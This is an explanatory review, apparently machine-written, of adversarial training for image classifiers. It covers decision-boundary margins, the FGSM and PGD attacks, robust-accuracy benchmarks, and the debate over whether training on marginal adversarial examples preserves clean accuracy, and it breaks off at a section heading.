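# Marginal adversarial examples in adversarial training: what they are, what they do for accuracy and robustness, and what they cost to find

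## Adversarial training and the distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, harder to fool. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image with its original, correct label. The method works, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. One proposed remedy is to train on marginal adversarial examples, which are images altered only until they reach the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. The case for this remedy depends on how far each original image is from the boundary.

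### Scores, boundary and margin

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 10,000 of the photographs reserved for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score for each class, $g_1(x), \dots, g_{10}(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $p_k = e^{g_k} / \sum_j e^{g_j}$, without changing their order.

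The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, so the prediction changes there. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines the margin of a correctly classified image as its distance to this boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong.

The size of a margin depends on the norm used to measure it, and the field mostly uses two. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the image's 3,072 colour values. The ℓ2 norm of $\delta$ is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the usual one on CIFAR-10, therefore lets every colour value shift at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Shifting all 3,072 values by the full amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, while the usual ℓ2 limit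 on the same images is 0.5.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin has an exact formula. Let $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The ℓ2 margin is $s(x)/\lVert w \rVert_2$, the usual formula for the distance from a point to a plane. For the ℓ∞ margin, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change shifts every value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers $s$. This lowers $s$ by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so $s$ reaches zero when $\varepsilon$ equals the ℓ∞ margin, $s(x)/\lVert w \rVert_1$. With weights 3 and 4 and a score difference of 10, the ℓ2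 margin is 10/5 = 2 and the ℓ∞ margin is 10/7, about 1.43.

The same sum explains why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. It grows with the number of inputs, so thousands of tiny shifts add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave nearly linearly over short distances. But there is no formula for a deep network's margin, because its boundary curves through thousands of dimensions. In practice, researchers estimate the distance by searching.

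### How an attack searches

An image $z$ is an adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ if the classifier gives its highest score at $z$ to a class other than $y$, the distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, and $z$ is a legal image, with all its values between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2020) state these conditions formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Such an image exists if the margin of $x$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and cannot exist if it is larger.

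An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. Whether the network is right or wrong doesn't show which change to the input would bring it closer to an error, so most attacks increase a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near one and rises without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

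The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which the attack does not change. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each number to plus or minus one, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the shift. The attack takes one forward pass (an evaluation of the network) and one backward pass (a computation of gradients back through it). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends FGSM for tasks that need a great many adversarial examples, such as adversarial training, because it needs so little computation.

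The fast gradient sign method takes little computation, but it can move an image far past the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to attack a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Two classes tie at the boundary, so confidence there could not have exceeded 50%.

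FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the entire journey. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here, $t$ is the step number, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection that brings the image back within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original if a step takes it outside. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each colour value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The search starts at the original image or at a random point near it. PGD-K means $K$ steps, which require $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes. A common setting, also used in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), is ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction take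 a colour value from its original value to the limit, which leaves six for adjusting the perturbation.

Neither formula includes a test for whether the prediction has changed. With two classes, the decision boundary is where $p_y$ equals one half and the loss is about 0.69. PGD keeps increasing the loss past that value until it runs out of steps.

### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained their digit classifier on an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. The version that now counts as standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They drop the clean half and state the goal as a min-max problem:

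$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss on an image the most for given weights. The outer part is the training, which chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average over images and their labels ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). The same $\varepsilon$ applies to every image.

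In each training step, with the settings of Wang and colleagues, the program draws 128 training images with their labels. It holds the weights fixed and runs ten steps of PGD on each image. It then feeds only the altered images through the network and computes the loss against the original labels. A final backward pass gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. By the time an image is drawn again, the weights have changed, so its old altered copy is out of date and the program has to repeat the attack. Each step takes eleven forward and eleven backward passes per image, compared with one of each in ordinary training.

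One way adversarial training could fail is that it updates the weights as if the attacked image were fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which image has the highest loss. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition held, but their worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

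PGD may also stop at a poor local maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led to the conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. FGSM was not an adequate substitute for PGD in training, because networks trained on FGSM images at a large $\varepsilon$ fitted those particular images and showed no resistance to PGD.

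### The price in accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named perturbation size. The attack has to be named because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes the measured robust accuracy an upper estimate of the network's true robustness at that perturbation size.

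Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and reported 82.92% clean accuracy, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy was 51.81% under PGD-10 at 8/255 and 46.74% under Croce and Hein's AutoAttack.

The lower figure is more trustworthy. PGD-10 uses a fixed step size and follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. That gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident, which stalls the attack even though adversarial examples exist. AutoAttack runs four attacks without hand-tuned settings, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published networks, robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed for all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

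One of those networks kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack in the set but 40.22% under all four attacks together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that PGD on that loss is close to the strongest possible gradient attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treats AutoAttack as the benchmark the field considers most reliable.

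*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of published robust models with that of the same architectures trained without adversarial training, a comparison the models' own papers seldom give. Its figure for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.02%. The 82.92% of Wang and colleagues is 10.1 points lower, or about a thousand more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Some of the gap may come from differences in training recipe, because Bunzel took the 93.02% figure from a public code repository that uses its own.

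Still, a loss of clean accuracy this large is not unusual. Bunzel found ordinary counterparts for 96 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate. More than half of the counterparts only had similar architectures, but the mean loss for the 41 exact matches was about the same, at 7.92 points. Mądry and colleagues found a similar loss in their own experiments in 2017, when a wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with PGD training.

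Adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy on every task. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly reduced their error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, though digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, even the best of Bunzel's matched models was 0.11 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Under the milder ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the best was 0.40 points more accurate.

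The gap between clean accuracy (82.92%) and robust accuracy (46.74%) means that the network classifies about 36 in every 100 test images correctly but with an ℓ∞ margin no larger than 8/255. These images make up more than two-fifths of its correct answers, even though it was trained at that perturbation size.

Margins also differ from image to image during training, while $\varepsilon$ does not. Suppose a photograph of a cat is 1/255 from the boundary with "dog", and a photograph of a lorry has a margin of 12/255. At $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the attack cannot move the lorry to the boundary, but it can push the cat far into the region classified as "dog", and the training step still uses the label "cat". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, illustrated this with a two-class example in which, from about the sixth of ten PGD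 steps, the altered points lay well across the boundary among the natural points of the other class. They attributed part of the lost accuracy to such points. If they are right, the single fixed $\varepsilon$ is more to blame than training on adversarial examples, which raises the question of whether training should push every image the full distance.

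## What makes an adversarial example marginal

To make a marginal adversarial example, training pushes an image only to the decision boundary or very near it, rather than the full distance. Researchers have used three stopping points: just inside the region of the correct class, on the boundary, and just past it. These points are very close together in pixel values, but the network's prediction is right at the first, tied at the second and wrong at the third.

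### Inside, on or past the boundary

*Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (Nie, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses "marginal adversarial samples" to mean images close to the decision boundary that do not cross it. The network still gives the correct class the highest probability, though only narrowly, so these images are not adversarial examples in Croce and Hein's sense. They are adversarial only in that an attack produced them by raising the network's loss.

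Ding and colleagues aim for the boundary itself. Their shortest successful perturbation is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{j \neq y} g_j(x+\delta) - g_y(x+\delta) \ge 0$$

The left side of the condition is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, and the length of $\delta^*$ is the margin. The condition includes zero, so a tie counts as an error. If ties didn't count, there would be no shortest perturbation, because for every point past the boundary there is another slightly closer to it. This definition is also stricter than the just-inside one because $\delta^*$ has to lead to the part of the boundary nearest the original image, while a just-inside image can be near any part.

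In practice, Ding and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smooth function, $\log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{g_j}$, because the gradient of the maximum jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, which made their training unstable. The new condition is met where the correct class has a probability of exactly one half. With two classes, that is the true boundary. If there are ten, the strongest wrong class may have a probability anywhere from 5.6% to nearly 50%, and the further it is below 50%, the further ahead the correct class still is, which puts the image inside the boundary. The examples in their training are therefore on the boundary or inside it, as far as the search is accurate.

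Zhang and colleagues use examples just past the decision boundary, which they call "friendly adversarial data". From the images within $\varepsilon$ of the original that the network misclassifies by at least a small margin $\rho$, they choose the one with the lowest loss. The margin is the loss computed with the correct label minus the loss computed with the label the network prefers. For the cross-entropy loss, this equals the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Distance from the original matters only in that it can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so a friendly example can be just past the boundary without being near the boundary point closest to the original.

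All three definitions concern altered images, whereas a near-boundary training image is an unaltered, correctly classified image with a small margin. The cat photograph that was 1/255 from the boundary with "dog" is an example. Wang and colleagues call such images "boundary samples". The lorry with a margin of 12/255 is not one of them, but an attack allowed to move it that far could still turn it into a marginal adversarial example. A training method can also use near-boundary images without using marginal examples. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that selects the images with the least certain predictions and runs PGD only on those. PGD can still move these images far past the boundary.

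### Distance and confidence gap

Nearness to the boundary can mean a small distance between images, in a stated norm, or a small confidence gap. The confidence gap is the probability the network assigns to the correct class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class. It is positive while the prediction is correct, zero on the boundary and negative past it. Computing the gap takes one forward pass, while finding the distance requires a search.

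Nie and colleagues chose the gap for that reason, although they call it the "relative distance". They count a search as successful if the altered image's gap is between 0 and 0.1. The search can reward a wider range of gaps, including some below zero, in which case it could return images just past the boundary.

A model with only two inputs, $a$ and $b$, shows how differently the two measures behave. Suppose that the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class is

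$$s = 3a + 4b - 5$$

and that the input is $(3, 1)$, so $s = 8$. (These inputs are plain numbers, without an image's limits of 0 and 1.) The ℓ2 margin is 8/5 = 1.6. A lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also gives the perturbation that achieves it, $-(s/\lVert w \rVert_2^2)\,w$, which here is $(-0.96, -1.28)$. The ℓ∞ margin is 8/7, or about 1.143, and the way to reach the boundary at that distance is to lower both inputs by 8/7.

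Neither perturbation is the shortest in the other's norm. The first changes $b$ by 1.28, more than the second's 1.143, and the second has a straight-line length of 1.616, slightly more than the first's 1.6. Both end on the boundary, but at different points, so which successful perturbation is shortest depends on the norm.

Lowering both inputs by $\eta$ changes the score difference to $s = 8 - 7\eta$. With two classes, the confidence gap is $\tanh(s/2)$. The last column below gives this gap after multiplying all the weights and the constant by 10.

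| Shift η | ℓ∞ distance left | Score difference s | Confidence gap | Gap with weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.143 | 8 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.571 | 0.571 | 4 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.9999 |
| 1.114 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.763 |
| 1.140 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 1.143 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halfway to the boundary, the original model's gap has fallen only from 0.999 to 0.964. Nearly half of the total fall comes in the last eighth of the distance. Nie and colleagues also found in their experiments that equal steps changed the confidence more sharply as the image approached the boundary. In this model, a hit requires $\eta$ between about 1.114 and 1.143.

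Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 makes the score difference $80 - 70\eta$. This is zero at the same $\eta$ as before, so the boundary has not moved and neither margin has changed. But a hit now needs $\eta$ between about 1.140 and 1.143, a window ten times narrower. The gap does not measure distance to the boundary, because at $\eta = 1$ the input is 0.143 from the boundary in both models, but the gap is 0.46 in the original model and 0.9999 in the scaled one.

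The scale of the scores can change during training because the cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling as its score lead grows. A network can therefore reduce its loss by scaling up its scores without moving the boundary. If it does, the same target of 0 to 0.1 brings the altered images closer to the boundary late in training than early on.

With ten classes, the same probability gap can correspond to different score leads. If the correct class has 55% and one rival has 45%, the gap is 0.1 and the score lead is 0.20. If the correct class has 19% and each of the nine others has 9%, the gap is still 0.1, but the score lead is 0.75.

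Within a single trained network, a measure that takes little compute could still rank images correctly by their distance from the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the score lead, also called the logit margin. Like *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), it distinguishes the logit margin from the distance to the boundary, and the two agree only on the boundary, where both are zero. Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 adversarially trained networks, used an attack called FAB to estimate the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images, and compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by score lead.

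Their statistic was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, so, leaving ties aside, the score lead ordered between 84% and 93% of all pairs of images correctly. That is good enough for many purposes. It doesn't conflict with the linear example, because multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the order of the images.

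The two exceptions were both trained with methods designed to enlarge margins directly. One, trained with the margin-based method of Ding and colleagues, had a $\tau$ of 0.28, which means that the score lead put about 64% of pairs in the right order. The other had a $\tau$ of 0.43. On each of these networks, a score-lead threshold set to catch 95% of the images with a margin of 8/255 or less would also flag about 83% of the images with larger margins, compared with 12% to 33% on the other networks. Two networks are too few to show that this kind of training causes the mismatch, but they show that a small score lead can be a poor guide to an image's distance from the boundary even in networks trained to increase that distance.

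### Images without a marginal version

Some training images have no marginal version, or only a trivial one. The simplest case is an image that the network already misclassifies. For Ding and colleagues, the shortest successful perturbation of such an image is zero, and their method trains on the unaltered image. Nie and colleagues leave such images out of their hit rate, which they calculate for MNIST over the 9,914 of 10,000 test digits that their network classified correctly. Their search also keeps the total shift along the gradient sign between zero and a maximum, so it cannot step backwards to bring a misclassified image to the boundary.

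The friendly definition selects the image with the lowest loss among those misclassified by at least $\rho$. If the original image is far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the selected image is closer to the correct class than the original. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues run does not select such an image, because it only raises the loss. In its simplest setting, it stops as soon as the prediction is wrong, so an image that is already misclassified goes into training unaltered.

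The opposite difficulty is an image with no boundary within $\varepsilon$, such as the lorry with its margin of 12/255 and a limit of 8/255. The three methods respond differently:

- Zhang and colleagues use the image with the highest loss within the limit, as ordinary adversarial training does.
- Nie and colleagues cap the shift at its maximum. The result may have a gap far above 0.1, in which case it counts as a miss.
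- Ding and colleagues set a maximum margin of their own, and images that exceed it contribute nothing to the objective.

A batch of training images from any of these methods can therefore contain images that are not marginal. The number depends on $\varepsilon$ and the network's current margins, and it changes during training.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Even where the boundary is within reach, a search may not find its nearest point. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use gradients to search step by step for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The distance to any misclassified image is at least the margin, so every distance such an attack returns is an upper bound on the margin. The distance returned for an image can vary with the attack and its settings. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the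 smallest distance for each image. This is the tightest bound the pool can give, but an attack outside the pool might still find a smaller perturbation.

A search along a single line is less likely to find the nearest boundary point. Nie and colleagues define their "absolute distance" as the smallest shift along the gradient sign that changes the prediction. In the two-class linear model, this line leads to the nearest boundary point in ℓ∞. With a third class it may not, even if every score is still linear. Suppose that the correct class's score exceeds the second class's by $2 - a - b$ and the third's by $4 - 4a + 4b$, and that the input is $(a, b) = (0, 0)$. The second class has a higher probability than the third, so it has more influence on the gradient of the loss, which points towards larger $a$ and larger $b$. Along that line, the second class ties with the correct one at a shift of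 1. But raising $a$ by 0.5 and lowering $b$ by 0.5 produces a tie with the third class, so the true ℓ∞ margin is 0.5, half the distance found along the gradient sign.

The altered image at the end of that line is still on the boundary, so the example is marginal despite the overestimate, but its perturbation is not the shortest successful one. This matters most for Ding and colleagues' proof that their training enlarges the margin, because the proof assumes that the search has found $\delta^*$.

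When a search misses the nearest boundary point, the size of the error depends on the shape of the boundary around the image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined this shape in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they used an optimizer to find a short perturbation that reached the boundary, then another at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also drew random mixtures of these directions and located the boundary along each one by repeated halving. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the nearest point was not on an isolated spike. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which should make estimates along straight lines more reliable for adversarially trained networks.

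This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a quick search will come close. An optimizer selected those directions because the boundary was near along them, and a single gradient may not point into the same set. The distances are also upper bounds, since Paiton and colleagues could not solve for the nearest point exactly either.

The vanishing gradients that can stall PGD also distort measurements of distance. In the linear example, the gradient's size is proportional to $1 - p_y$, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. That probability is about 0.0003 for the original model and about $10^{-35}$ with the weights multiplied by 10. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying the weights by 20 instead would bring the probability to about $10^{-70}$, far below the smallest number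 that single-precision arithmetic can represent. The gradient would then round to zero, and FGSM would leave the input unchanged.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, observed this in real networks. They estimate the size of a network's decision boundary by drawing random points and counting those from which FGSM finds an adversarial example within a short distance. When they trained networks well past the epoch with the lowest test loss, points far from the boundary increasingly had vanishing gradients, many of them exactly zero. They advise using a different attack in such regions. Even where the gradients are usable, their counts are lower bounds, because FGSM can miss a nearby boundary and make the point look farther from it than it is.

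The estimates seem better than these problems might suggest for adversarially trained networks near real images. Ngnawé and colleagues checked their FAB distances by computing the share of test images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255, which should equal the robust accuracy at 8/255. This share differed from the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack by 1.3 percentage points on average across the CIFAR-10 networks. The check is not fully independent, because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB. It also compares only totals at one perturbation size, so the distances for individual images could still be wrong.

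A lower bound on the margin requires a proof rather than an attack. If the score lead can change by at most $L$ per unit of ℓ2 distance, an image with a lead of $q$ is at least $q/L$ from the boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this guarantee, which it credits to Tsuzuku and colleagues. In the linear model, $L$ is 5 and the bound is 8/5, which equals the ℓ2 margin. Multiplying the weights by 10 gives 80/50, the same bound, because dividing by $L$ cancels the change in scale that makes the confidence gap unreliable. For deep networks, computing $L$ exactly is intractable, and a safe overestimate of $L$ can put the bound far below the true margin. Methods that need a boundary point for every training image therefore rely on attacks, which may overestimate the distance.

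## The argument that marginal examples protect accuracy

The case for marginal examples is a chain of five claims:

1. For some training images, the fixed perturbation size ε is larger than the margin.
2. The attack pushes those images deep among inputs of another class.
3. Training the network to give the original label there distorts the boundary and lowers clean accuracy.
4. Stopping the attack at the boundary removes that pressure.
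5. Lowering the loss at the boundary still pushes the boundary outward, so the network keeps gaining robustness.

Most of the argument about accuracy comes from *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019). Ding and colleagues provide the theorem that supports the last claim.

### Some margins are smaller than ε

This is true, but the share of images varies a lot. It is large on test images, about 36 in 100 for the ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues, but can be much smaller on training images, because the network has been trained on them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ε of 0.031 (about 8/255). It classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly. Under PGD-10, it classified 43.51% of test images correctly and, going by the reported gap between test and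 training images, about 93.5% of training images. So when training ended, that attack could reach the boundary for only about 6 in 100 training images.

Training with a larger ε leaves more images with very small margins. Ding and colleagues trained a network with an ℓ2 ε of 2.5, five times the usual limit, and estimated the margins of 500 random training images after every epoch. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, and some had grown beyond 2.5. That 37.8% presumably includes misclassified images, whose margins count as zero. With their own margin-based method, 20.4% of the margins were below 0.05.

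The claim also holds for more images early in training. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0.00%, so if adversarial training starts from such a network, nearly every image has a margin below ε at first.

### The attacked images lie among another class

"Another class" can mean the class that a person would see in the altered image, or the class that the current network predicts.

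For Balaji and colleagues, an image's class is what a person would see in it. They argue that adversarial training at 8/255 sets the network an impossible task, because the sets of allowed images around photographs of different classes overlap. Their example is a bird from the CIFAR-10 training set that has images of deer, none of them in the training set, less than 8/255 away. They say a network that labels everything within 8/255 of that photograph "bird" will unavoidably misclassify such deer when they appear at test time.

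Yang and colleagues checked whether the sets around photographs of different classes overlap in real data. For each training photograph, they searched for the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, or about 54/255. Between a test photograph and a training photograph of another class, the smallest was 0.220, or about 56/255. Two sets of radius 8/255 can only overlap if their centres are within 16/255 of each other, and the closest pair is more than three times as far apart. They also found no overlap in three other datasets after setting aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Of these, SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had the smallest margin. Its minimum distance was 0.094, while sets of radius 0.031 would touch at 0.062.

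Researchers measure the lost accuracy on the test images, and none of these lies within 8/255 of a training photograph of another class. Something other than overlap must therefore cause the loss.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is correct on every image and on everything within $r$ of it. This classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An image moved by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class, while every other class is at least $2r - r = r$ away. The CIFAR-10 distances give an $r$ of 0.106, about 27/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

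That conclusion has two gaps. First, the measurements cover only a sample of photographs, as the paper acknowledges, and closer pairs may exist that are too rare to turn up in CIFAR-10. Second, a robust classifier can exist without training being able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists. The sign of one input value gives the label, so a learning algorithm easily finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. A robust classifier has to use the relation between the label and the other input values, and there are so many candidate relations that the right one is hard to learn from data.

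The ℓ∞ norm can also overstate how different two photographs are, because two that agree almost everywhere can still be 0.212 apart in a single colour value. So even if photographs of birds and deer are far apart in this norm, a small change to every pixel might still make a bird look like a deer.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined attacked images directly. They used an unusually robust network, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. The three people were on average 25 points less accurate on these images than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and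 no person gave it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, at least two of the three people chose the same wrong class as the network.

That is about 280 images, so nearly 3% of the test set had a version within 8/255 that looked to people like a particular wrong class. Another 4% or so had a version that was unclear. These figures are rough because they come from three raters, all from the research team. They also depend on the network, since people are more easily fooled by attacks on robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that attacks run during training produce invalid images too. Balaji and colleagues were right that the true class can change within 8/255, but on this evidence it changes for a small minority of images.

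Zhang and colleagues use the other meaning, the region of the current network. They call the problem "cross-over mixture" and acknowledge that it may be visible only in the outputs of the network's inner layers, not in the pixels. To show it, they trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes, first on natural images and then with attacked ones added, and projected the seventh layer's outputs onto two dimensions. The natural images formed two separate groups. The groups were badly mixed after 20 steps of PGD, but only slightly mixed when PGD was stopped at the first wrong prediction.

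This result is consistent with the distances between photographs, because an attacked cat can be far from every photograph of a dog in pixel values and still produce dog-like outputs in the seventh layer. But the experiment is less informative than it looks. The eighth layer computes the class scores from the seventh layer's outputs, and PGD works by driving those scores towards a wrong class. Finding mixed outputs in the seventh layer is therefore nearly the same as finding that the network confidently misclassifies the attacked images.

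If "another class" only means the region the network currently assigns to that class, then every successful attack puts an image there, and adversarial training is meant to move that region. So the harm must come from how the network responds.

### Fitting the original label there lowers clean accuracy

Two photographs on a line can illustrate when a deep example is harmful. A bird is at 0, a deer is at 10, and the network's boundary is at 2, far too close to the bird. An attack with an ε of 4 moves the bird to 4, well inside the region labelled "deer", and the deer to 6. Training on both attacked copies pushes the boundary away from the bird until it lies between 4 and 6, where each photograph has a margin of at least 4, so training on the bird's copy helped even though it was deep in the wrong region.

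With an ε of 6, the copies move past each other, with the bird's at 6 and the deer's at 4. No single boundary between the photographs can then give both copies the right label. Balaji and colleagues describe this impossible task, which arises only when ε is more than half the distance between the photographs. For the closest pair in CIFAR-10, half the distance is 27/255.

A real network has thousands of input dimensions, and its boundary can bend to fit one image while fitting others worse. The most direct evidence that a large ε does damage comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three values of ε. Clean accuracy was 85.14% at 8/255, 68.86% at 16/255 and 10.90% at 24/255, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. When they instead increased ε from zero to its final value over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy at 24/255 was 58.36%.

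Both runs ended at the same ε, so training failed at 24/255 because that ε was applied while margins were still small. Overlap between the sets around different photographs can't explain the failure, since the closest pair is 54/255 apart and sets of radius 24/255 meet only at 48/255. This is good evidence that overshooting the margin can ruin training, but weak evidence about the usual setting of 8/255, where the gradual schedule gave 85.63% accuracy, only half a point more than the fixed one.

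Yang and colleagues instead attribute the lost accuracy to poor generalization in adversarially trained networks. Their network fitted 93.5% of the attacked training images, which it could not have done if many of the labels had contradicted each other, but it did poorly on new images. If poor generalization is the main problem, ordinary remedies for it should help, so they tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20%, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 slipped from 43.51% to 43.07%. In one version of TRADES, a variant with separate loss terms for accuracy and for stability under attack, dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%.

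Some of the accuracy loss can therefore be reduced without changing ε, but ε may still contribute to it. A network may fit deep examples by bending its boundary around each one, and many such bends could cause errors on new images. Balaji and colleagues also frame their hypothesis in terms of generalization.

When an attack changes what a person sees in an image, keeping the old label is a mistake, and two studies tested how classifiers label such images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports an experiment with 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, altered to turn them into different digits. Where people agreed that the digit had changed, a robust classifier gave the new label 38% of the time and a baseline classifier 54%. For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), one of the researchers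 edited 50 test images by hand and 40 people judged the results. Again, the more robust models tended to match people's labels less often. Both studies show networks that have learned to ignore changes that matter, but they measured this on altered images, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost on clean ones.

### Size or direction

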